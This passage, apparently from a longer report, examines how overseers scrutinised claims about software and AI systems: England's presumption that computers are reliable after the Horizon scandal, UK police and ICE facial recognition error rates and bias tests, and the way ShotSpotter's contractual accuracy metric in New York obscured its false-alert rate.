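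Published cases are likely to favour the rival view, that strong claims attract scrutiny, because people usually hear about a false absolute claim only after someone has investigated it. If an auditor believed a claim and looked elsewhere, and no scandal followed, the only evidence may be the system's absence from the audit programme. A fair study would therefore start from a list of all systems in use, including those that nobody has criticised. It would also separate checks made before a scandal from those made afterwards, since Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts, received intense scrutiny only in the end.

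An experiment could avoid most of these problems. Researchers could give inspectors descriptions of ten systems and enough money to test three. They would randomly assign each description either an absolute claim or a bounded one. If inspectors chose the systems with absolute claims less than half the time, this would be direct evidence that such claims divert testing.

### When the law presumes that the computer is right

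A legal presumption is the extreme case of believing a claim before checking it. In criminal trials in England and Wales, courts presume that a computer producing evidence was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

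Before 2000, the rule was nearly the reverse. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred courts from relying on a computer-generated document until someone had shown that the computer was operating properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the document's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without a replacement. The presumption replaced it in 2000. Since then, the prosecution has had to prove that the software worked correctly only after the defence has shown that it may not have.

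The best-known prosecutions under this presumption involved Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, which was ordinary software rather than AI. Horizon recorded transactions in local branches, and when it showed money missing, the Post Office prosecuted many of the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. The Post Office called the system robust and, DIGIT notes, denied its faults for years. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people based on Horizon's figures.

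To challenge those figures, a sub-postmaster needed evidence about a system the Post Office controlled. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that sub-postmasters were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to find the faults. The presumption therefore left the testing of the software to people who were poorly equipped to do it.

It also directed attention to the software's overall accuracy instead of its precision. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 branches have a real shortfall because someone stole money, and a software fault creates a false shortfall in another 50. The software is right about 99.5% of branches, so it usually works properly. But the cases that reach a court come from the 150 branches where it reports a shortfall, and a third of those shortfalls are false.

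It's hard to tell how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case in which anyone quoted the presumption against a sub-postmaster. But Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that computer evidence came before the courts with a presumption that nobody could question it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Both may be right, since nobody needs to cite the rule if everyone in a courtroom takes the computer's reliability for granted. However, the judges might have trusted the Post Office even without the presumption, because it was a large and respected institution.

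Horizon also shows a weakness in the rival view that strong claims invite scrutiny. Every shortfall a sub-postmaster disputed was a possible counterexample to the Post Office's claim, but prosecutors could treat it as evidence of theft. The prospect of liability did not make the Post Office more open either. Lord Beamish said it spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position.

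### Where the reform stands

The Ministry of Justice began reviewing the presumption in January 2025 with a call for evidence, which closed that April. It proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, including the output of AI, accounting programs and automated fraud detection. That would exclude evidence that a device merely records, such as photographs and text messages. Any reform would presumably cover a facial recognition match but not the photographs themselves.

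In response, Probable Futures, a group of academics, called both section 69 and the presumption outdated because the criminal justice system now uses AI models whose outputs are uncertain. In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, Thimbleby wants to reverse the presumption and expects insurers to help cover the gap between the reliability courts want and what manufacturers provide. An insurer that had to pay for errors would have its own reason to test the software, as a vendor offering a warranty does.

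Successive governments have resisted fully reversing the rule because computer evidence is so common. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* quotes ministers as saying that almost all criminal cases rely on it to some extent, and that changing the rule could delay trials. Since nobody can test everything, this is a reasonable objection to demanding expert proof for every document, but a weaker one to testing a single accounting system on which hundreds of prosecutions depend.

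In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords to abolish the presumption that computer evidence is reliable. Courts could have admitted such evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, another supporter, cited a letter from the minister saying that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He said that criminal courts in both countries still functioned. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to deal with the problem through court rules instead.

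Those rules are likely to change less than the amendment would have. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked correctly. The committee approved a draft, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The draft is meant to make lawyers follow existing conditions for admitting evidence, which mainly concern business records and information that people supplied to a machine. It would not necessarily expose a fault in the software.

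The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, also omitted the draft change, leaving the part on hearsay evidence, where it would go, as it was. Most of these rules took effect on 5 October 2026. The presumption remained in force, and a defendant who disputed a computer's output still had to find initial evidence that it might be wrong.

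## Facial recognition: what police and immigration agencies told their overseers

British police treat a facial recognition match as intelligence rather than evidence, so criminal courts have had little reason to examine the software behind it. Regulators, inspectors, legislators and the judges who review police policy are mainly responsible for checking it. How closely they have examined it has depended more on what the police disclosed and which questions each body set out to answer than on how highly the police praised the technology.

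### The Metropolitan Police trials

Between 2016 and 2019, London's Metropolitan Police ran ten test deployments of live cameras, beginning at the Notting Hill Carnival. According to Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, two researchers from Essex University, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, observed this work as independent reviewers. In their own 2019 report on the trials, Fussey and Murray followed 42 alerts from six of the deployments:

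| What happened after the alert | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Police staff judged that the faces did not match | 16 |
| Officers lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| An identity check showed that the system was wrong | 14 |
| An identity check showed that the system was right | 8 |

The force divided its errors by all the faces scanned and put its error rate at about one in 1,000. Fussey and Murray divided by the number of alerts instead, and could confirm only 8 of the 42 as correct, or 19%. Newspapers reported that the system was wrong 81% of the time, but that isn't quite right either, because it counts as errors 20 people whose identity nobody established. Among the 22 people whose identity officers checked, the system was right about 36% of the time, though with so few checks the true figure could plausibly be between 17% and 59%. Even if all 20 unconfirmed alerts had been correct, a third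 of the 42 would still have been wrong.

Fussey and Murray measured outcomes in operation, the closest of the five levels of scrutiny. The force's low error rate did not deter them, since they were already on site and could see what happened to each alert. They warned that it was "highly possible" that a court would find the force's use of the technology unlawful, but as academics they had no power to act on their findings. The force still began using the cameras operationally in 2020, as London Assembly member Zoë Garbett notes in her record of the deployments (*The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, 2026).

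### A laboratory test and a court challenge

In the same year, the Court of Appeal held that a different force, South Wales Police, had breached privacy, data protection and equality law, partly because the force had never satisfied itself that its software was free of unacceptable bias. Wilding reports that forces then paused live deployments for nearly two years.

The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm that both forces used, NEC's NeoFace, and published its results in 2023. At one setting, with 10,000 faces on the watchlist, the algorithm detected 89% of listed people and raised about one false alert for every 6,000 passers-by. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that setting, but found one at lower thresholds.

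The Metropolitan Police cited the test as evidence that its technology was free of bias. Wilding reports that Fussey publicly disputed this, saying few scientists, if any, would consider the evidence sufficient. The arithmetic supports him, because at one false alert per 6,000 people, testers would need about 60,000 Black passers-by to see ten false alerts among them. The laboratory had about 400 volunteers of all ethnicities.

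The force has since published a more impressive figure from a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. It said the cameras had scanned almost half a million faces and issued "just one false alert", according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. The Home Office credits the pilot, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, with 173 arrests. If these figures are complete, the system did very well by both measures. It raised fewer than one false alert per 100,000 faces, even allowing for chance, and under 1% of its alerts were wrong.

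But at the rate from the 2023 test, a crowd that size would have produced about 80 false alerts. A stricter threshold, a shorter watchlist or better software could explain the gap. So could a narrow definition of a false alert, such as one that excludes alerts an operator dismissed. Statewatch pointed out that the force had not released its full evaluation, so outsiders could not tell which explanation was right. The force said its annual report, due around October 2026, would cover the project.

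One misidentification reached the High Court. In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. At the hearing, the barrister for the police called misidentification "a vanishingly small problem".

In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the court did not examine that claim. It said it was concerned only with whether the force's policy was lawful, not with the merits of the technology. It refused to admit expert reports on the system's reach and effectiveness because they did not help answer that question. It decided that the policy's rules on where, why and against whom officers could use the cameras were clear enough, and dismissed the case.

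The legal question before the court therefore limited its review to the force's documents, and nothing in its summary suggests that the force's confidence influenced it. The claimants also did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the duty to consider equality. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Afterwards, the force's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, welcomed the judgment and added that "Live Facial Recognition works" (*Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*), a claim that may be true but that the court had not considered.

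### The Police National Database

Police also use facial recognition to search stored photographs. In January 2014, Alastair MacGregor, the first biometrics commissioner, heard that police were planning to make custody photographs searchable by face, and asked them to keep him informed. Three months later, he learned at a meeting of police chiefs that 12 million images were already in the Police National Database and that the search function had gone live five days earlier. (The Home Office dates the function to 2013.)

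Forces ran 3,360 searches in 2014 and nearly 20,000 in 2021. The Home Office then upgraded the algorithm, and the number rose to 85,000 in 2022. In tests that year, the department found that the new version returned seven times as many correct matches, but that it produced more false positives for women than for men and that its performance varied between racial groups. These findings appear in Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, along with an account, from internal police documents, of what happened next:

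- In September 2024, police chiefs learned that a new test by the National Physical Laboratory had found the system more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under.
- The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy between forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias.
- Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.
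- The council reversed its decision the following month.

At the current rate of about 25,000 searches a month, that fall would cut the number of searches with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. The council's documents describe this as a significant loss of "operational effectiveness". That depends on how many of the 10,500 missing leads would have been correct, and nobody has published that figure. If most of them pointed to the wrong person, the higher threshold would have saved detectives time.

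The Home Office published the laboratory's results on 4 December 2025, the day it opened its consultation on new laws. At one setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. In its summary, the department said the algorithm was more likely to include some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances". It also said the system returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use.

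The next day, the data protection regulator published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the ICO, said the regulator had learned of the bias only the previous week. She called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, "despite regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies".

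The test results and the ICO's complaint are public, while the account of the lobbying rests on documents that journalists have seen. Together they suggest that secrecy was the main reason for the lack of scrutiny. An independent laboratory had tested the algorithm thoroughly, but the regulator that could have acted on the results did not receive them for more than a year. Keaney did not complain that anyone had assured the ICO that the system was unbiased, so there is no evidence that a strong claim misled it. She also didn't say whether the ICO had ever asked to see test results.

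Two other weaknesses may have contributed. Five bodies shared oversight of police facial recognition, which the government itself considers inefficient, and the post of biometrics commissioner was vacant for just under a year before William Webster took it up in November 2025 (Biometric Update, *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*). In response to the results, Webster asked the Home Office to consider how it would give overseers prompt access to test data and warnings of bias in future.

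### What the regulator's audits covered

The ICO had been auditing police use of facial recognition while it was unaware of the bias. In August 2025, it reported a "high level of assurance" that the procedures of South Wales Police and Gwent Police complied with data protection law. The audit covered live cameras and searches of stored images. But the ICO (2025) said that its audits focus on governance and the use of personal information "rather than a detailed assessment of the technology". Its auditors looked at matters such as staff training, data retention and impact assessments.

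An auditor can do that work well without discovering that an algorithm makes a hundred times as many mistakes with one group as with another. The ICO acknowledged this limit and said its findings did not amount to approval for other forces. Still, someone who reads only the words "high level of assurance" could easily assume that the ICO had checked how often the system was wrong.

After the bias became public, the regulator asked police forces to do more testing themselves. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, published in March 2026, it said that all forces should routinely test for bias and discriminatory outcomes. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*, the regulator's recommendations to Leicestershire Police, which searches stored images but was not using live cameras, included training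 staff and describing the force's use of the Police National Database in its policy.

By August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* that the ICO found compliance "inconsistent overall", and that checking systems for accuracy was one of the areas needing improvement. The auditors had therefore noticed that forces were testing too little, though they did not test the systems themselves.

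### Essex Police tests its own cameras

Essex Police, one of the five forces, had paused its use of live facial recognition cameras before the ICO's audit because of possible problems with accuracy and bias. The audit required the force's consent. The public learned of the pause from the ICO in March 2026.

Essex Police worked with its vendor on the software and commissioned researchers from the University of Cambridge to test the system. In the study, 188 actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were in use. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system correctly identified about half of the people on the watchlist. It was more likely to identify men than women, and significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups.

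False alerts were very rare, but four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of all participants. If errors were equally likely for everyone, a result at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If three of the six had been Black, that probability would have been 17%, so the finding depends on a single case and needs a larger test to confirm it.

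The detection rate of about half is the more surprising result. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the same vendor's technology, the system found 89% of people on the watchlist at one setting. The software version, settings and watchlist may have differed, but the gap is large enough to show why a police force should not present a laboratory figure as the system's performance on the street. The laboratory also found that the system detected Black men most often and White men least often, although the difference was not statistically significant.

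Of the deployers in the UK cases, Essex Police did the most to check its own system. It noticed a possible problem, stopped using the system and paid for an outside test, whose unflattering results became public. It now says it has revised its procedures and is confident enough to start again, while monitoring the results for bias. An oversight body could reasonably ask for the street test to be repeated on the updated system first. In its November 2026 announcement, the Home Office said only that the algorithm in the vans it funds "has already been independently tested", without giving the results.

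### Do officers catch the mistakes?

Defenders of the technology argue that its error rate matters less than critics suppose, because a trained person checks every match. Two people check each match from the Police National Database, and the investigating officer must also look for other evidence. When a live camera raises an alert, an officer on the street decides what to do and needs reasonable grounds to make an arrest, according to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*. Defenders can also cite the new national algorithm, which made no errors at some settings in laboratory tests, and the Home Office's statement that live cameras in London led to more than 1,300 arrests between January 2024 and September 2025.

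The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined the human checks in a November 2026 report, which the Home Office had requested when it published the bias results. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage, inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and required further enquiries. Some made too few enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted.

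Police ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary of the inspectorate's findings by a company that sells face comparison software. Police chiefs considered 56% normal in 2024, although the two figures may not cover the same searches. The 74% is also far higher than one would expect from the laboratory's false positive rates. Either the right person was in the database in most of these searches, or the system returns wrong people much more often in practice than it did in the laboratory. Forces could find out by recording what happened after each match, but CaraComp reports that they do not always log their searches.

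The figures give the defenders some support. About 216,000 searches returned a possible match, and only a few wrongful arrests have come to light, so officers must be rejecting a great many wrong suggestions. In November 2025, police chiefs' documents recorded that forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. But people who are arrested do not always learn that a computer picked them out, and two cases show that the human check can fail badly:

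- In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town more than 100 miles away that he had never visited. He offered evidence of work meetings on the day of the crime, but spent ten hours in a cell. Thames Valley Police later accepted that bias in the technology may have contributed. It denied racial profiling, on the grounds that officers had compared the images themselves.
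- South Wales Police apologised and paid damages to a Black man whom it had wrongly arrested for stalking offences. He was 32nd on the list of suggested matches.

The second case shows that a low error rate can mean little when a search returns a long list. Only one person can be the suspect in the picture, so if the list shows 32 different people, at least 31 of them are wrong matches. Police forces in the United States also describe matches as leads, yet at least nine wrongful arrests involving facial recognition had been documented there by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One of the people arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail.

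HMICFRS went further than the ICO by looking at what investigators did with matches. Nothing in the published summaries suggests that it ran the algorithm itself or measured how many matches were correct. The inspection came after the government admitted a problem, when the search function had already been in use for more than a decade. Reassurance may have reduced scrutiny, but secrecy would explain the timing equally well, since inspectors could hardly respond to results they hadn't seen.

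Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said the police remained committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately. He was pleased that inspectors had recognised its "exciting possibilities".

### The planned watchdog

On 4 November 2026, a week before the inspectorate reported, the Home Office announced a new legal framework for police use of facial recognition. A single independent body will take over and expand the work of existing overseers. The law will also make clear that police technologies must be "rigorously and independently tested" for bias by age, gender and race. The government intends to set detailed rules in a statutory code of practice and to write a separate code for shops and other businesses.

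A general duty to test would stop strong claims from influencing which systems get tested. But it would not have exposed the bias in the Police National Database, because the Home Office had already commissioned an independent test. Exposing that bias would have required a duty on the police and the Home Office to send the watchdog the results promptly, along with any later decision to change the threshold.

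The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner supports the plan, but has asked who will decide whether a technology works well enough to use and how national standards will emerge. He has also seen forces follow different practices at recent live deployments.

### Mobile Fortify

In the United States, immigration officials reportedly made a stronger claim with less published evidence. Mobile Fortify is a phone app that lets immigration officers photograph someone in the street and search government databases for the face. In October 2025, the news site 404 Media published a statement by Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee. He said officials from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By his account, they also said an officer could ignore evidence of American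 citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated the person was a foreigner.

This is a congressman's report of what officials told him, and ICE has not published it as a policy. If his report is accurate, the claim is riskier than anything the British police have said, because it removes the safeguard they cite when defending facial recognition, that officers look for other evidence before they act. An officer who believes a match is definitive has no reason to look for other evidence, and may disregard it when the person offers it.

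The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, has defended the app as lawful and accurate. It said the app uses a deliberately high matching threshold and searches only a limited set of immigration records. It did not publish an error rate with that statement.

The best official evidence about testing is the department's inventory of its AI systems, published in January 2026. It named NEC, whose algorithm the Metropolitan Police had used, as the app's vendor. It classed the app as "high-impact" and already deployed, but listed ICE's assessment of its impact as unfinished. Federal policy requires agencies to complete that assessment before they deploy a high-impact system. NEC's algorithms have done well in laboratory tests, but those tests do not show how the app performs on hurried phone photographs of people who may be struggling or looking away.

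In January 2026, 404 Media reported testimony from an Oregon court case about a woman whom immigration officers had detained. An officer scanned her face twice, and the app returned two different names, both wrong. Because the names differed, even someone who did not know her real name could have told that at least one was wrong. One case is not enough to estimate how often the app fails, but it is enough to refute the claim that a match is definitive.

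The claim did attract attention. Democratic senators led by Ed Markey had already asked ICE in September 2025 how it had tested the app's accuracy, and they wrote again in November. Early in 2026, Democrats in Congress introduced bills to restrict or ban the technology, and Illinois and Chicago challenged the app's use in a wider lawsuit over immigration enforcement. But the Democrats were in the minority in Congress, so they could not compel ICE to hand over test results.

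Internal oversight had also weakened before most of this happened. In March 2025, the department dismissed most of the staff of its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which investigated complaints about its conduct. In February 2026, the department's inspector general, a separate watchdog with a right to see its records, began auditing how the department collects, stores and protects biometric data. The audit's stated subject was privacy and security, so even a thorough investigation might not establish how often the app misidentifies people.

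## Gunshot detection and crime prediction: which number was promised

A performance claim is easier to check when a vendor writes it into a contract and agrees to pay if the system falls short. New York City's police department has such a guarantee for ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and alerts the police. But the guarantee covers how much known gunfire the system misses, while most of the dispute is about how many of its alerts are wrong.

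### How a noise becomes an alert

ShotSpotter works in four stages:

1. Sensors on rooftops and lamp posts pick up loud, sudden noises. New York has more than 2,000 of them.
2. Software works out where the noise came from by comparing when it reached each sensor. It also filters out sounds that it classifies as something else, such as fireworks or helicopters.
3. An employee of the vendor listens to the recording, looks at the shape of the sound wave, and either publishes the noise as gunfire or dismisses it.
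4. The police receive an alert with the location and the number of shots, and can send officers.

In New York in June 2023, the first three stages took 43 seconds on average.

*SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023) reports that human reviewers rejected 94% of the 691,392 noises in Chicago that the software classified as gunfire over eleven months of 2021. Max runs the forensic science division of the public defender's office for Cook County, which includes Chicago, so he has a professional interest in challenging gunshot detection evidence. He argues that either the software or the reviewers must be making many mistakes. However, the vendor describes the software as a filter, and a filter designed to pass nearly all gunfire would also pass many other noises. In that case, the accuracy of the alerts depends heavily on the reviewers, and Max found no large study of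 how often they are right.

### Where the 97% comes from

The vendor, which changed its name from ShotSpotter to SoundThinking in 2023, has long advertised the system as 97% accurate. In a reply to critics, ShotSpotter said the figure included a false positive rate of 0.5% and came "directly from police department reporting". Police departments can tell the company if they think an alert was wrong or the system missed a shooting, and the company then reviews the incident and decides whether there was an error. If nobody disputes an alert, the company counts it as correct.

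The company paid a consultancy to check the figure. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) covers about 672,000 alerts from 2019 to 2021, and puts accuracy at 97.69% and the false positive rate at 0.36%. The false positive rate here is the share of alerts that were false, not the share of non-gunfire noises that triggered an alert, so it implies a precision of 99.64%. The consultants checked the company's records for consistency and redid its calculations, but relied on its decisions about which complaints were justified.

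Edgeworth recognised that some customers might rarely report errors. When it excluded the tenth of accounts that reported least, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence that a few customers who seldom report errors were not distorting the average. But if nearly all customers report only a small fraction of the errors, excluding those who report least won't reveal it.

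Max gives a reason to suspect that they do. In response to a subpoena, the company listed only 27 notices from Chicago's authorities in 2020 asking it to reclassify an incident. Yet Chicago's inspector general examined 41,830 police responses to alerts from 2020 and part of 2021, and in 89% of them officers had found no evidence of a gun crime. As Max acknowledges, some of these alerts may have been correct, because gunfire can leave no trace. But an officer who finds nothing usually can't tell whether the alert was wrong, so has no error to report.

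A controlled test avoids this problem because the tester knows what made each noise. Max describes one in which the company fired guns in car parks and playing fields on a quiet autumn night, with sensors placed unusually close together. It measured missed gunfire but not false alerts. He contrasts it with the testing of a rival system, SECURES, in two Virginia cities. Outside organisations planned and ran that test, and they set off firecrackers as well as guns to measure both kinds of error. They also warned that any police force would have to repeat the test in its own area.

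Courts could have demanded something similar. The company says its evidence has been used in more than 200 court cases and has survived at least 16 hearings on whether it was scientifically acceptable. Max considers those decisions a failure of oversight because judges admitted the evidence without proper error rates.

### New York's guarantee

The NYPD added a performance standard when it renewed its contract in 2021. The company promised to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers, and to locate it within 25 metres. The promise excludes guns with silencers and small-calibre ammunition. If the company misses the target in a borough for at least two months of a quarter, the city gets a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees.

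The formula for the score appears in the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, which the city's financial watchdog released in June 2024:

score = published alerts / (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

A missed incident is a confirmed shooting that the sensors did not detect. A false negative is one that they detected but that the software or a reviewer dismissed. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company published 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5. Its score was therefore 105/(105 + 25 + 5), or 78%. (The target took effect in March, so this result did not earn the city a credit.)

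The formula counts every published alert as a success, even if the noise was a car backfiring. The table shows how the February score would change in three hypothetical cases.

| Manhattan, February 2022 | Alerts | Known failures to alert | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual figures | 105 | 30 | 78% |
| Twice as many alerts, same failures | 210 | 30 | 87.5% |
| 165 extra alerts, all false | 270 | 30 | 90% |
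| Same alerts, five times as many failures | 105 | 150 | 41% |

In the second and third rows, the company improves its score without detecting any more gunfire. A false alert raises the score and a wrongly dismissed shot lowers it, so a reviewer who is unsure about a noise has a reason to publish it.

The last row is relevant because the police can report a missed alert to the company only if they know about the shooting. SoundThinking often points out that people report less than a fifth of gunfire to 911. If the police likewise hear about only one in five of the shootings that the system misses, the 30 known failures in February represent 150 missed shootings. The system would then have detected at most 41% of the gunfire, even if every alert was correct.

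There is no evidence that the company padded its alerts to meet the target. Manhattan's score rose to 89% by December 2022, when the company published 143 alerts and had 18 known failures. If the company had published only 105 alerts in December, as it did in February, the score would still have been 85%, so most of the improvement came from fewer known failures. The company told the auditors that noise and dense buildings in Harlem had made detection difficult, and that it had moved and replaced sensors there. The extra alerts may also have been real gunfire.

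Performance in Manhattan fell short of the guarantee in eight months of 2022, and the auditors confirmed that the city received credits for two quarters. But the penalty was small. A vendor that failed in every quarter would lose eight weeks of fees a year and keep about 85% of its income from that borough. The guarantee is therefore weak evidence of the vendor's confidence.

### What the auditors counted

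The comptroller's auditors also looked at what officers found when they responded to alerts. The police treat a shooting as confirmed if there is physical evidence, video, a victim, a witness or a 911 call. In June 2023 they recorded the following results:

| Result of the first investigation | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
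| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

In each of the eight months that the auditors examined, officers confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts. The auditors estimated that officers spent 427 hours in June on alerts they did not confirm.

The NYPD and SoundThinking replied that an unconfirmed alert may still be a real shooting. The NYPD said later investigation might confirm some of these alerts, although it does not track this. In *Misinformation in the NYC Comptroller's Report*, SoundThinking called it "erroneous and a perilous assumption" to treat unconfirmed alerts as false, because people who fire guns leave quickly and often pick up the casings.

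If the police classified the other alerts correctly, the system's precision in June 2023 could have been anywhere from 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, to 95%, if every one was real. The evidence therefore does not support the CBS News headline *ShotSpotter technology sends NYPD after false alarms 87% of the time*, or the later statement by the comptroller, Brad Lander, that the system sent police to "car backfires and other loud noises" nearly 87% of the time.

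But even the most favourable reading conflicts with the company's advertised figure. The 47 unfounded alerts alone are 5% of the total, about 14 times the 0.36% that Edgeworth reported. New York in 2023 may have differed from the company's other customers in earlier years. A simpler explanation is that customers don't report most of the false alerts they find.

There is also some evidence that many unconfirmed alerts are false. Brooklyn Defender Services (BDS), which represents people accused of crimes and opposes the technology, obtained the NYPD's records of 75,266 alerts between 2015 and 2024. The police had confirmed 16.57% of them. Around 4 July the number of alerts more than tripled and the confirmed share fell, as one would expect if reviewers were mistaking fireworks for gunfire. But some people also fire guns to celebrate, so fireworks may not explain the whole increase.

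The audit also found evidence in ShotSpotter's favor. Nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, so the police might not have known about them without the system. Officers also reached the scene of an alert 1 minute 38 seconds faster than they reached outdoor gunfire reported by phone, which is a real benefit but much smaller than the five minutes the company had advertised. The NYPD thinks the comparison understates the benefit because it leaves out the time people take to call.

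The city could narrow the range for precision fairly cheaply by having outside experts listen to 100 randomly chosen unconfirmed alerts, mixed with recordings of known gunshots and fireworks to test the experts' reliability. This would estimate the share of unconfirmed alerts that were real gunfire to within about ten percentage points, plus any error the experts introduced.

### How the guaranteed figure replaced the relevant one

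The auditors recommended that the NYPD publish the share of alerts that it confirms, develop a better measure of accuracy, and evaluate the system thoroughly before renewing the contract. The police replied that an evaluation before renewal was "not feasible" and that people unfamiliar with the data might misinterpret it. They accepted only two of the five recommendations, to keep following up on the 90% target and to pay their bills on time.

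SoundThinking also used the target to answer its critics. Its formal response to the audit said that it usually exceeded "the 90% accuracy standard" in its contract (SoundThinking, 2024). When it announced the contract's renewal, it reported an average "accuracy rate" of 94% for the previous year (SoundThinking, 2025). If the company used the contract's formula, this is the number of published alerts, right or wrong, divided by the sum of published alerts and known failures. Most readers would take it to mean that 94% of alerts were correct.

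A guarantee can divert scrutiny even when the vendor keeps its promise. The contract makes one figure easy to check, because both sides have to record it and money depends on it. The police monitor that figure, the vendor publicises it, and anyone who asks about accuracy gets a precise and true answer to a different question.

However, the guarantee doesn't fully explain the police's reluctance. According to BDS, the NYPD had kept records since 2015, six years before the guarantee, of which alerts it confirmed, but had never published the results. The guarantee gave the department a better figure to cite than the one it was already withholding. The guarantee also didn't stop the comptroller's auditors from making their own calculations with police data, the third of the five levels of scrutiny. They did not test the system, so they could not say how many of the 771 unconfirmed alerts were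 real.

The comptroller also lacked the power to act on what his auditors found. In February 2025 he refused to register the renewed contract, but only because the NYPD had added an option for an extra year and had not obtained the necessary legal approvals. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) explains that his power over registration covers procedure, not performance. Thirteen days later, SoundThinking announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. The city's technology office, another possible overseer, had told a council hearing that its role under the law on algorithmic tools was mainly transparency, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on ShotSpotter tool used by NYPD* (2024).

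During the dispute over registration, Lander complained that the contract had no penalty for false alerts, and SoundThinking replied that the contract had strict performance standards with financial penalties. Both statements are correct, because the penalties apply only to missed gunfire. Smart Cities Dive reported that Lander wanted a clause reducing the fee if, for example, the police could not confirm more than half of the alerts. The company would have failed that test in every month his auditors examined. But the clause would give the company a reason to dismiss doubtful noises, including some real shootings, and would make its income depend on how hard officers looked for evidence. A contract with targets for both kinds of error would be harder to manipulate, especially if an independent party occasionally tested the system with known sounds.

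Other cities are still buying gunshot detectors, with mixed support. Detroit's council renewed its ShotSpotter contract by five votes to four (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter more than two years ago. In November 2026, its council gave the city's procurement chief 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay (Lum, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, 2026).

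On 2 December 2026, Phoenix voted to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on a rival system, FireFLY. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) describes a police statement that response times in the areas concerned had fallen from 18 minutes to 12, and a limited 2021 university study that gave "preliminary support" but recommended a more rigorous evaluation. Neither shows how many of FireFLY's alerts are correct. Two reviews published in 2026 found no consistent evidence that gunshot detection reduces crime or improves public safety, although they mostly covered other systems.

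### "Twice as accurate" as whom?
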